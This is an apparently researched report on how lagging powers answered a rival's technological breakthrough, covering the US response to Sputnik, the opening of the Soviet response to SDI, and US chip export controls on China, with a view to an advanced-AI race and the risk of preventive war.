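# How lagging powers responded to rivals' breakthrough technologies: Sputnik, the Strategic Defense Initiative, chip export controls and AI

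## What can a country do when a rival moves ahead in technology?

A country that falls behind a rival in an important technology can spend more to catch up, look for a cheap way to offset the rival's advantage, make at home what it can no longer buy, negotiate, or use force against the rival's programme. A lagging power is a country that is behind in this way, or believes it is. The United States believed it was behind after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Soviet Union feared falling behind after the United States announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, and China has been behind in advanced chips since well before American export controls tightened in October 2022.

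None of the three attacked the rival's programme, but other states in comparable positions have done so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have gone to war because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, though they doubt that two nuclear-armed states would readily go to war over AI. The three peaceful cases therefore raise the questions of what held these governments back and whether it would also hold back a country that was losing a race for advanced AI.

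### The three cases

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The rocket was the same type as the SS-6, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that the Soviets had flown successfully that August (RealClearHistory, *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, 2021). Many Americans concluded that their country was behind in the one weapon nobody could stop in flight.

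On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defences that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers, interceptors and weapons based in space. Soviet leaders relied on their missiles to deter an American attack, and now had to consider that the United States might one day be able to shoot down many of those missiles.

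On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the processors designed to train or run AI models, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Such export controls ban the sale of certain goods, software or services to certain foreign buyers, or require sellers to get a license first. Chinese companies had depended on American chip designs and on foreign factories and machines.

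These events differ in kind. The Soviet Union had already put Sputnik in orbit, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it pass overhead. The launch suggested a lead in missiles that outsiders could not easily measure. SDI was a research programme that promised a capability nobody had in 1983, so Soviet planners had to decide how much to spend on countering a system that might never work. With the chip controls of October 2022, the United States, which was already ahead, tried to keep China from buying the means to catch up, rather than unveiling a new device of its own.

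The difference affects which responses make sense. A government that has seen a rival's feat can try to repeat it. If the rival has only a research programme, the government has years to prepare an answer, or to negotiate limits before there is anything to deploy. A government that has lost its suppliers must find new ones or make the products itself.

### The possible responses

The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied how states react to a rival's new way of fighting in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Some adopt it, some counter it, and others align with the leader or stop competing. Horowitz argues that the choice depends on how much money and organizational change the innovation requires, and how much of each the state can manage. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so most navies that worry about American carriers have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead.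 Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but little reorganization.

Aligning with the leader or dropping out may suit a middle power. Neither was attractive to Washington, Moscow or Beijing, since in each case the leader was the main adversary. That leaves six responses:

- Racing means spending more money and effort to match or overtake the rival in the same technology. Germany raced Britain before 1914 by building dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that Britain had introduced in 1906.
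- Countermeasures are specific devices or tactics that make the rival's system less effective. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, list a version of the Soviet SS-11 missile that carried penetration aids, devices such as decoys that help a warhead get past defences.
- Indigenization means replacing foreign technology with domestic products and suppliers. A Chinese company does this when it trains its AI models on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's.
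- Bargaining means trading concessions or accepting mutual limits. The United States and North Korea ended their 1994 nuclear crisis, for a time, with a deal known as the Agreed Framework.
- Sabotage means damaging a programme covertly, without an open attack. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry that was carrying heavy water, a material for Germany's nuclear research, out of occupied Norway.
- Preventive attack means using open force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to strike. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

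Governments usually combine several of these options. Racing normally produces a symmetric response, which is the same kind of system as the rival's. Countermeasures are one form of asymmetric response, which counters the rival's system with something different and usually cheaper, such as submarines against aircraft carriers.

The examples of bargaining, sabotage and attack all come from Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. They fit the question here imperfectly, because in most of them the state that attacked or considered attacking was ahead of its target. Israel was far ahead of Iraq and Syria in nuclear technology, and the United States was far ahead of North Korea. The Allied campaign against the Norwegian heavy water plant comes closest to an attack by a lagging power, because British and American scientists feared that Germany was winning the race to the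 bomb. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so they did not have to weigh the risk of starting one.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

*Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks by their motive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. It attacks preventively when it expects the military balance to move against it and would rather fight sooner than later. Politicians often use "preemptive" for any attack that comes before the enemy's, and the US National Security Strategy of 2002 used it for action against threats that were not yet fully formed.

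Preemptive wars are very rare. The standard example is the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel destroyed the Arab air forces because it expected a coordinated assault. RAND calls it arguably the only clear case in a century. Preventive attacks are more common, and include Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually not a preventive one, which makes prevention more politically damaging. Some cases fall between the two. At the time of the Osirak raid, Israel faced a distant threat but believed it had only a short time to remove it.

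Preemptive and preventive attacks also require different knowledge. A leader considering preemption can in principle count the enemy's existing forces, but has to guess whether the enemy has decided to use them. Prevention requires forecasting forces that do not exist yet, and such forecasts can go wrong. German leaders went to war in 1914 partly because they thought industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, but they overestimated that growth.

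A strike on Soviet rocket factories in 1957, on American laser laboratories in 1983 or on American data centres today would be preventive, unless the rival was also about to attack. The textbook preventive attacker is a strong state that sees a weaker one rising, as Germany saw Russia, whereas a lagging power would be attacking a leader that was pulling further ahead. In both cases, the attacker strikes because it expects its position to get worse and the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit the power it will gain, which is known as a commitment problem.

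Such attacks still happen. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and launched new airstrikes on 28 February 2026. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that President Trump's stated aims included ensuring that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. The results of the 2025 strikes were still partly unknown a year later. *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (Murphy, 2026) reported in June that Iran had not told the UN's nuclear inspectors what had happened to the bombed sites, or to the uranium there that it had enriched to near bomb grade. Like Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

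### Real and perceived lags

A government acts on what it believes about its rival, even when that belief is false. The Soviet Union did lead in launching satellites, but after Sputnik the American government and public also believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in deployed ICBMs that did not exist.

Greg Thielmann, a former US diplomat and Senate staffer, reports in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that in late 1957 the CIA forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and US Air Force intelligence forecast 500. By the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had deployed two. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the number at four, still far below both forecasts. The first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, about four months before the first Soviet one went on duty, and the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the years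 of the alleged gap.

The error had several causes. Analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians then compared that maximum with the number the United States planned to build. The Pentagon did not start estimating what the Soviet Union probably would build until January 1960. Both the Air Force and Democratic candidates in the 1960 election stood to gain from high estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked at the time why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

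The CIA has been gentler on the forecasters. Its *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and an internal draft paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), blames the crisis on the shock of the Soviet advances that began in the summer of 1957. The agency was defending its own work, but the point about shock is plausible, because the Soviets' visible success in space made people ready to believe in a missile lead they couldn't see.

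Americans felt behind again in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union fitted many of its ICBMs with several separately aimed warheads each. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to this. So the United States had recently thought of itself as behind when it began SDI, which made the Soviet Union the lagging power.

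It was uncertain whether SDI would produce the shield it promised, and any Soviet lag behind it lay mostly in the future. China, by contrast, was already behind in chips before the US export controls of October 2022, which aim to keep it behind.

A country can also lag in one technology while leading in overall power. Norris and Cochran estimate that at the end of 1957, almost three months after Sputnik, the Soviet Union had 53 bombers able to reach the United States, with about 152 bombs. American strategic bombers had about 2,460, or 16 times as many. The Soviet figures are rough, since Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. The United States panicked about being behind when it was well ahead in the means of fighting a nuclear war. A state in that position can withstand losing a technological lead for a few years, while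 a state with no other source of strength cannot.

### Second-strike capability

In all three rivalries both sides had nuclear weapons, unlike in the cases of Osirak or the strikes on Iran. The most important factor is whether a state has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A government that bombs a rival's laboratories has to expect that the fighting may spread. It might hope to destroy the rival's nuclear forces at the outset if they are vulnerable, but it cannot escape retaliation if enough of them would survive on submarines at sea, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos.

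The strength of this restraint varied a good deal. It was overwhelming in 1983. At the end of that year the Soviet Union had some 9,200 strategic warheads by Norris and Cochran's count, the American arsenal was of similar size, and neither side could hope to disarm the other. Part of the alarm over SDI came from the fear that a shield might stop the Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike, leaving the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. In 2022 China had a few hundred warheads and the United States had several thousand, many of them on submarines, so a Chinese attack on the American homeland would have risked China's destruction.

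Fear of retaliation against its own territory explains much less about American restraint after Sputnik than about Soviet restraint in 1983 or Chinese restraint now. In 1957, when the United States was the lagging power, the Soviet Union had no ICBMs in service. It had 53 bombers that could retaliate, and as far as is known it did not keep them on alert, so a surprise attack might have caught most of them on the ground. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes Soviet intercontinental weapons in this period as "a kind of veneer" over a military built for war on its own continent. Still, any bomber that got through could have destroyed a city, and Soviet forces could have attacked Western Europe.

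Governments have considered such attacks even against rivals that already had nuclear weapons. Some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered hitting Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, as Fuhrmann recounts.

### What three peaceful cases can show

Three cases without a war cannot show how likely a lagging power is to hold back. If a power in this position attacked one time in five, three in a row would still all hold back about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The attack rate would have to be above roughly 63% for the chance of three peaceful outcomes to fall below one in twenty. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent and alike, but they involve the same few countries and differ in kind.

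A better estimate needs both cases in which countries attacked and cases in which they held back. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Countries were more likely to attack when they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, so the finding does not transfer directly to the United States and China, but it is a reason not to treat fear of retaliation as the whole explanation for restraint.

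There is no such record for AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through scenarios instead and judge the probability of a preventive war to be low in absolute terms. Sputnik, SDI and the chip controls can help with this kind of reasoning because they show what leaders thought they stood to lose by waiting and what else they could do. One can then ask whether the same would be true of a country falling behind in AI.

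## How did the United States respond to Sputnik?

The United States responded mainly by racing. It sped up missile programmes begun years earlier, made its bombers harder to destroy on the ground, set up two agencies and spent more on science and education. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected his advisers' most expensive proposal, a nationwide system of fallout shelters, and thought the public was more frightened than the facts justified.

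### What the Sputniks showed

Sputnik 1 weighed 84 kilograms and did little more than transmit a radio signal. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November 1957, was more impressive. It carried 508 kilograms of payload, including a dog named Laika, according to *One Small Ball in the Air*, a chapter of NASA's history of its own origins. The satellite that the United States tried and failed to launch a month later weighed about one and a half kilograms.

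A rocket that can put half a tonne into orbit can also carry a heavy nuclear warhead between continents, so the launches supported the Soviet announcement in August of a successful ICBM test. They were much weaker evidence of a usable weapon. A satellite can be tens of kilometres off its planned orbit and still be a success, but a missile that lands that far from an airbase has missed its target. A warhead also has to survive the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. Soviet engineers had not solved that problem, and the dummy warheads in their August and September tests broke up on the way down. American engineers were further along. When Eisenhower spoke on television on 7 November, he displayed a nose cone that had come back intact from a test flight, as NASA recounts.

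Two satellites could not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had or could build, but Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, announced that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". In January 1958 Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told the National Security Council (NSC), where the president discussed defence and foreign policy with his senior officials, that according to secret intelligence the Soviet Union had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower guessed, "shooting from the hip", that the Soviets were having trouble with the missile, because in his experience armies test a weapon more often as it nears completion. The exchange appears in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*.

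### Why Eisenhower was calmer than the public

Eisenhower had photographs of the Soviet Union that he could not use to reassure the public without admitting to spy flights over the country. American U-2 planes had been taking them since July 1956 from about 70,000 feet, higher than Soviet defences could reach. Robert Sprague, an electronics executive who advised the government on air defence, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague* (1986) that before these flights the CIA did not know where Soviet missiles were or how many existed. The planes flew too rarely to cover the whole country, so the photographs could not rule out hidden missiles. But shortly after Sputnik 1, Allen Dulles told the NSC that analysts had seen fewer heavy bombers on Soviet airfields than they had expected, according to a record in the archive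 of nuclear documents kept by ICAAD, a human rights organization.

Eisenhower also considered the overall military balance, in which the United States was far ahead. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that on 4 November he told a group of outside advisers that aircraft would remain the main means of delivering nuclear weapons for another five years, and that the United States could strike the heavier blow until then. American bases surrounded the Soviet Union and could threaten it from many directions. He thought the critical period was about five years away. He also repeated what a group of scientists had told him a few days earlier, that the country was not behind but would have to make great efforts to avoid falling behind.

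Sputnik also helped the United States. The administration was planning reconnaissance satellites and worried that other countries would object to flights over their territory. Sputnik 1 crossed dozens of borders, and no government protested. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing freedom of passage in space. Eisenhower then asked about the reconnaissance satellite.

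Eisenhower did not think the United States had run and lost a satellite race. He told reporters on 9 October that nobody had ever suggested to him that there was a race, and described Sputnik as "one small ball in the air". This was a fair description of its military value, but it persuaded few people. In 1955 the government had given the job of launching the first American satellite to a new project, Vanguard, instead of the Army team that already had a suitable rocket. Vanguard's director, John Hagen, told senators that with a higher priority he could have beaten Sputnik 1 into orbit. Quarles conceded that in retrospect the job should have gone to the Army.

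### The Gaither panel

The advisers whom Eisenhower met on 4 November belonged to the Security Resources Panel, informally called the Gaither panel after its first director, H. Rowan Gaither. The NSC had authorized the study in April, six months before Sputnik, to compare fallout shelters with other ways of protecting civilians. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel records that more than ninety people took part. Sprague became director when Gaither fell ill. He later recalled that a RAND study had persuaded the panel to broaden its scope. The argument was that the Soviet Union would probably never start a nuclear war if the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) were safe from surprise attack, and that preventing a war would save more lives than any shelter.

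The panel delivered its report on 7 November, four days after Sputnik 2. The government declassified all but a short passage in 1973, and Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted it with a sceptical foreword in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976). The panel estimated that Soviet output was just over a third of American output but was growing one and a half times as fast, and that the two countries were putting about the same amount into their armed forces and heavy industry. It concluded that existing defences would not protect American civilians, so their safety depended on SAC's ability to retaliate, which a surprise bomber attack at a time of low international tension might already destroy. The panel warned that the Soviet Union might have ICBMs by 1959, and that SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them.

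Its recommendations fell into two groups. The more urgent one would cost $19 billion over the five years from 1959 to 1963 and was meant to protect and enlarge the forces for retaliation:

- SAC should keep its crews ready enough for perhaps 500 bombers to take off, armed and fuelled, after radar had detected an incoming attack. It should also spread its aircraft over more bases and protect many of them in hardened shelters.
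- The planned force of ICBMs should grow from 80 to 600, and the planned force of intermediate-range missiles (IRBMs), which could reach the Soviet Union only from bases overseas, from 60 to 240.
- The Navy should get its missile submarines into service sooner and build about three times as many of them.

The other group would cost $25 billion and included fallout shelters for the whole population, stronger air defences and a system to protect cities from missiles. Together, the two groups would cost $44 billion, adding nearly $9 billion a year to an annual defence budget of $38 billion. The panel thought the country could afford the whole programme, since defence would still take a slightly smaller share of the economy than it had during the Korean War.

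When the council discussed the report, Eisenhower said that the country must neither panic nor become complacent. He asked how much of their income Americans would agree to give up, and whether the programme would require economic controls, which his administration had abolished. He said that if the people in the room were sitting in the Kremlin, they would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the population. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, added that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height. He feared that spending too much on weapons and shelters would leave the United States too little for the economic and political contest. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records both men's remarks.

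The council turned down the national shelter programme on 16 January 1958. Budget bureau officials calculated that the government could pay for the panel's most urgent measures over five years and still have a surplus, but that shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit. Cost was not the deciding argument, as the council recorded in its formal decision. Dulles thought that "burrowing into the ground" would weaken the country's will to retaliate, and that allies who could not afford shelters would feel abandoned. Vice President Richard Nixon doubted that the country could survive 40 million deaths any better than 60 million. Eisenhower thought it was no use planning to recover from destruction on that scale, which would leave two "wounded giants". The council agreed only to study cheaper measures, such as putting shelters in new federal buildings.

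Eisenhower was much more receptive to the panel's advice on SAC. He agreed that it should disperse its bombers and complained that dispersal was slow. He also shared the panel's impatience with rivalry between the services, and in 1958 he got Congress to pass a law that gave the secretary of defense more power over them. He funded research on missile defence but would not commit to deployment, because he doubted that an effective system was possible in the 1960s.

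### Missiles and bombers

Most of the weapons that the United States fielded in the five years after Sputnik were already in development before the satellite's launch in October 1957. Eisenhower dated the real start of the ballistic missile effort to 1954 and 1955, when designers could see how to make a hydrogen warhead light enough for a missile to carry.

| Programme | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
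| --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas and Titan, the first ICBMs | Top national priority since 1955; Atlas flight tests from June 1957 | Planned force up from 80 to 130 by January 1958 |
| Polaris, a missile for submarines | Navy programme since 1956, due in service in 1963 | First patrol in November 1960 |
| Minuteman, a smaller ICBM with solid fuel | Early research on engines and design | Development approved in 1958; first missiles on duty in late 1962 |
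| Thor and Jupiter, the IRBMs | Flight tests in progress; Britain willing to host Thor | Planned force up from 60 to 120 by January 1958; bases in Britain, Italy and Turkey |
| Bomber alert | First crews on ground alert from 1 October 1957 | About a third of SAC's bombers on alert by 1960 |

The acceleration took a few months to start. At Senate subcommittee hearings that opened on 25 November, Quarles said that American rocket programmes had not sped up since Sputnik, because there was no need. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader who chaired the hearings, replied sarcastically that Americans could apparently have adequate defence "and eat their cake too". Neil McElroy, the new secretary of defense, had also told the NSC on 14 November that the armed services wanted programmes that would exceed the $38 billion ceiling, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the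 345th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). By then Eisenhower had accepted that spending would have to rise above that figure, partly because of inflation. In January 1958 he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion in extra defence money for the current year, mainly for missiles, bomber bases and early warning.

Besides adding to the total, Polaris and Minuteman addressed the panel's main worry, that a surprise attack might destroy the forces for retaliation. Atlas and the first version of Titan used liquid fuel, which crews had to load before launch, and the earliest Atlas missiles stood above ground, where a nearby explosion could wreck them. Polaris missiles were carried on submarines, which could hide in the ocean. Minuteman used solid fuel that stayed in the missile, so it could wait in an underground silo and launch within about a minute.

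The missiles in Europe were a stopgap, since intermediate-range missiles were available sooner than intercontinental ones and could reach Soviet targets from there. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957), from 27 November, Dulles said that the United States would need only one or two squadrons on the continent for diplomatic purposes by the end of 1959, in addition to those it had promised Britain. NATO leaders accepted the idea in December. Britain eventually received 60 Thor missiles, Italy 30 Jupiters and Turkey 15. The missiles stood in the open and were easy targets. The United States withdrew all of them in 1963, once it had better ones.

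### ARPA, NASA and education

On 7 November Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his special assistant for science. Later that month he moved an existing committee of scientists into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee. On 7 February 1958 the Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to run advanced research, including military space projects, outside the competing military services.

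In its first full test, on 6 December 1957, the Vanguard rocket rose about a metre and exploded in front of the world's press. The Army team, which had been ordered on 8 November to prepare a launch, put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958. It carried a radiation detector from the Vanguard programme, whose readings led to the discovery of the Van Allen belts, zones of intense radiation around the Earth.

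ARPA might have kept the whole space programme. Killian warned Eisenhower at the end of December that many scientists strongly opposed military control because they expected it to restrict research to military aims. Congressional leaders suggested other agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission. The White House preferred to build on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian body that had researched flight since the First World War. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July 1958, and it opened on 1 October with about $340 million and 8,240 staff, all but 240 of them from the old committee. Eisenhower had little interest in space feats for their own sake. He told Republican leaders in February 1958 that the country had no enemies on the Moon, and that he would rather have a good Redstone, a short-range Army missile, than hit the Moon.

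The National Defense Education Act, which became law on 2 September 1958, authorized roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Before Sputnik, proposals for federal aid to students had repeatedly stalled in Congress over race, religion and the fear of federal control of schools. Adding "defense" to the title helped this one pass. Congress also raised the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research at universities, to about $134 million for the 1959 fiscal year, roughly three times the previous year's budget.

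### The missile gap

The belief in a Soviet missile lead persisted after these measures. Johnson's subcommittee heard 73 witnesses in six weeks, according to NASA's *60 years ago*, and in December 1957 the *Washington Post* published the substance of the secret Gaither report. Sprague blamed the leak on his co-director, William Foster, and on Paul Nitze, a former State Department official on the panel's staff, who feared that Eisenhower would ignore their advice. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

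Eisenhower thought a missile gap was possible. In early 1960, he and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed that if one opened in 1961, new American missiles would close it by 1962, and Strategic Air Command's bombers would remain a threat in the meantime, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*. This position was sounder than predicting exactly how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, because it would be right even if the worse forecasts came true, provided the bombers could survive a first strike.

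Satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union did not lead in long-range missiles. The first successful American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. In September 1961 the CIA and the other intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still several times too high. The following month Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, dozens of ICBMs and six Polaris submarines carrying 96 missiles. He said that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

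The reason the Soviet Union built so few ICBMs is less certain. Sprague thought that Soviet leaders knew the U-2 was photographing their exposed missiles and decided to wait until they could put missiles underground. The better explanation is probably that the SS-6 was a poor weapon. It was good for launching satellites, but it needed an enormous launch site and hours of preparation. The Soviet Union deployed fewer ICBMs than the United States until the late 1960s. By then the United States had more than 1,000, well above the 600 that Eisenhower had declined to order.

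### Was Eisenhower's restraint wise?

Historians generally accept that Eisenhower judged the danger better than his critics did. Stephen Ambrose's *Eisenhower: The President* (1984) praised his calm after Sputnik as perhaps his greatest service to the country. David Snead's *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* found that the president assessed the Gaither panel's advice methodically and by consistent principles, while the panel based its conclusions as much on its members' preconceptions as on evidence.

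Most criticism of Eisenhower's response concerns its politics. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), thought the policy prudent but faulted him for failing to ease the public's fears. NASA similarly says his greatest error in the crisis was failing to see the first satellite's psychological effect. His attempts to play down Sputnik made him seem out of touch, which helped the Democrats win heavily in the 1958 congressional elections, as did a recession. Secrecy explains only part of his failure to reassure the public. He could have publicly cited the size of the bomber force, and he could have let the Army launch a satellite in 1956 or 1957 at little extra cost.

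Accounts also differ on how restrained Eisenhower was. According to the foreword to the 1976 reprint of the Gaither report, the administration did not carry out the report's recommendations, "save for a slight increase in defense spending". Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* credits the panel with increases in defence spending and the nuclear arsenal. The two accounts differ partly because they are based on different measures. The total budget rose modestly, and Eisenhower rejected the costliest proposals. But the planned IRBM force doubled within ten weeks of the report, the planned ICBM force grew by more than half, and SAC changed how it operated. Eisenhower came to regret the results, and by late 1960 he was dismayed at how much destruction the new nuclear war plan would cause beyond any military need.

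### Did anyone propose striking first?

Preventive war had open supporters in Washington before Sputnik. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be ready to start a war to compel peace, and the White House disavowed his remarks. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. In 1954 Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war was "an impossibility today" and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

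The Gaither panel's findings could have revived the idea. Its timetable of the military balance ran from 1957 to after 1970. In the first period, ending in 1959 or early 1960, the United States could make a "decisive" air attack on the Soviet Union, and either side might almost completely disarm the other with a surprise attack on its bombers. In the next period, the Soviet Union would probably have ICBMs and the United States would have no warning system or defence against them. Someone who accepted both judgements could conclude that the United States should attack before 1959. The panel instead wrote that once SAC's bombers were on alert, "this could be the best time to negotiate from strength", and that the timetable showed the importance of seeking an arms agreement. Nixon thought the government could safely publish the panel's recommendations but not its timetable. According to another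 council record held by ICAAD, he agreed that publication would be dangerous because of the effect on allies and other countries.

The official records of 7 November contain no proposal to strike first. After the main NSC meeting, Eisenhower took a smaller group to his office, where Sprague gave him information too sensitive for the full council. Sprague said that on a recent day when SAC was not on alert, few of its bombers could have taken off between radar detection of Soviet bombers and their arrival. He added that Soviet air defences had improved, and offered both facts as reasons to get more bombers ready faster. Dulles asked a question, and the meeting ended without further discussion. In the larger meeting, Dulles had strongly endorsed only one of the panel's points, that the United States must always be able to retaliate heavily enough to deter the Soviet Union from starting a war.

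These records do not rule out that someone raised the idea of preventive war that day. The State Department printed a summary of the private briefing by the council's executive secretary, but not the separate memorandum by Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster. Dulles also discussed the report separately with the president on 7 November. An official who wanted to argue for preventive war would have been more likely to do so in private than in front of dozens of people.

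The best-known story about striking first comes from Sprague's 1986 interview and is about General Curtis LeMay, who had built SAC into the main American nuclear force. Sprague said he visited SAC's headquarters in September 1957, saw that its bombers could not escape a surprise attack and asked LeMay why he was not worried. LeMay answered that his own intelligence would show him Soviet bombers massing for an attack, and that he would destroy them before they took off. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy." Sprague was amazed but relieved, because he feared the United States might otherwise lose its bombers.

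If LeMay said this, he was describing a preemptive attack, not a preventive one. More startling, he seemed ready to act without the president's authority, but the evidence for this is weak. Sprague was remembering a private conversation after almost 29 years. Jerome Wiesner, another panel member on the trip, remembered LeMay saying something milder, that his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind, which would leave the decision with the president. LeMay had also left SAC that July to become the Air Force's vice chief of staff, so by September General Thomas Power commanded the bombers. Sprague also misremembered other events that autumn. He recalled that only Dulles commented at the NSC meeting on 7 November, but the minutes include long remarks by Eisenhower and others. Sprague himself was certain that Eisenhower had no secret understanding with LeMay.

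Written policy after Sputnik also distinguished prevention from preemption, though officials used the words loosely. The 1959 statement of basic security policy, published in the State Department's *National Security Council Report*, called preventive war to reduce Soviet or Chinese military power "not an acceptable course". A draft annex to the previous year's policy, which the council official S. Everett Gleason circulated in *Memorandum From Gleason to the NSC Planning Board*, rejected it in nearly the same words. The State Department's *Draft Paper*, a strategy document from the same period, says that the United States would consider "preventive war" only when convinced that an all-out Soviet attack was imminent. It therefore left open the option that this report calls preemption.

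The phrase "first strike" can mislead in the same way. When Eisenhower insisted in 1960 that the armed services have one firm plan for the "first strike", he was settling a dispute over how to coordinate the opening wave of American attacks, which the Navy was discussing as retaliation. The United States was also prepared to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army invaded Western Europe, but in that case the Soviet Union would have started the war. Officials rejected preventive war even though some of them thought the country would soon be in much greater danger. The comparison of all three cases considers why.

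The Strategic Air Command's alert made preemption less necessary. Under a procedure first called "Fail Safe" and later "Positive Control", bombers could take off on warning of an attack and turn back if the alarm proved false. A commander who feared losing his aircraft on the ground could therefore launch them without starting a war. Polaris submarines reduced the need for preemption further, because those at sea could survive an attack on American bases without having to move.

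## How did the Soviet Union respond to the Strategic Defense Initiative?

The Soviet Union first tried to stop SDI through negotiation. In 1985 it approved a research programme that resembled SDI, but by 1987 its leaders preferred cheaper countermeasures, most of which they never built. The response probably cost too little to damage the Soviet economy much. The known documents contain no plan to attack the American programme itself.

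### Why a shield looked like a threat

In *President Reagan's SDI Speech* (1983), Reagan said a defence against ballistic missiles would probably take decades to develop. He ordered only research, which became a formal programme in January 1984. By June 1987 its managers planned to deploy a defence in three phases, starting in 1992 with interceptors that would destroy targets by colliding with them. Lasers and other beam weapons would follow around 2000.

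*Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* (Huber, 1985), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that favoured SDI, gives the usual times for the four phases of a missile's flight. In the boost phase, the engines burn for about five minutes. The missile then spends two to four minutes releasing its warheads and decoys, which coast through space for about 20 minutes. The warheads fall through the atmosphere in the last minute or so. The boost phase is the best time to attack, because the hot exhaust is easy to see and a single hit destroys all the warheads on board. But the defender's weapons must be within reach of the launch site during those few minutes, which is why SDI's designers wanted to put them in orbit.

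Even a missile defense that let many warheads through could look dangerous to Moscow. Suppose, for illustration, that it could stop 1,000 warheads. If 9,000 arrived together, 8,000 would still get through. But if an American first strike had already destroyed all but 1,000 Soviet warheads, the same defense could stop the entire retaliation, leaving the Soviet Union without a second-strike capability.

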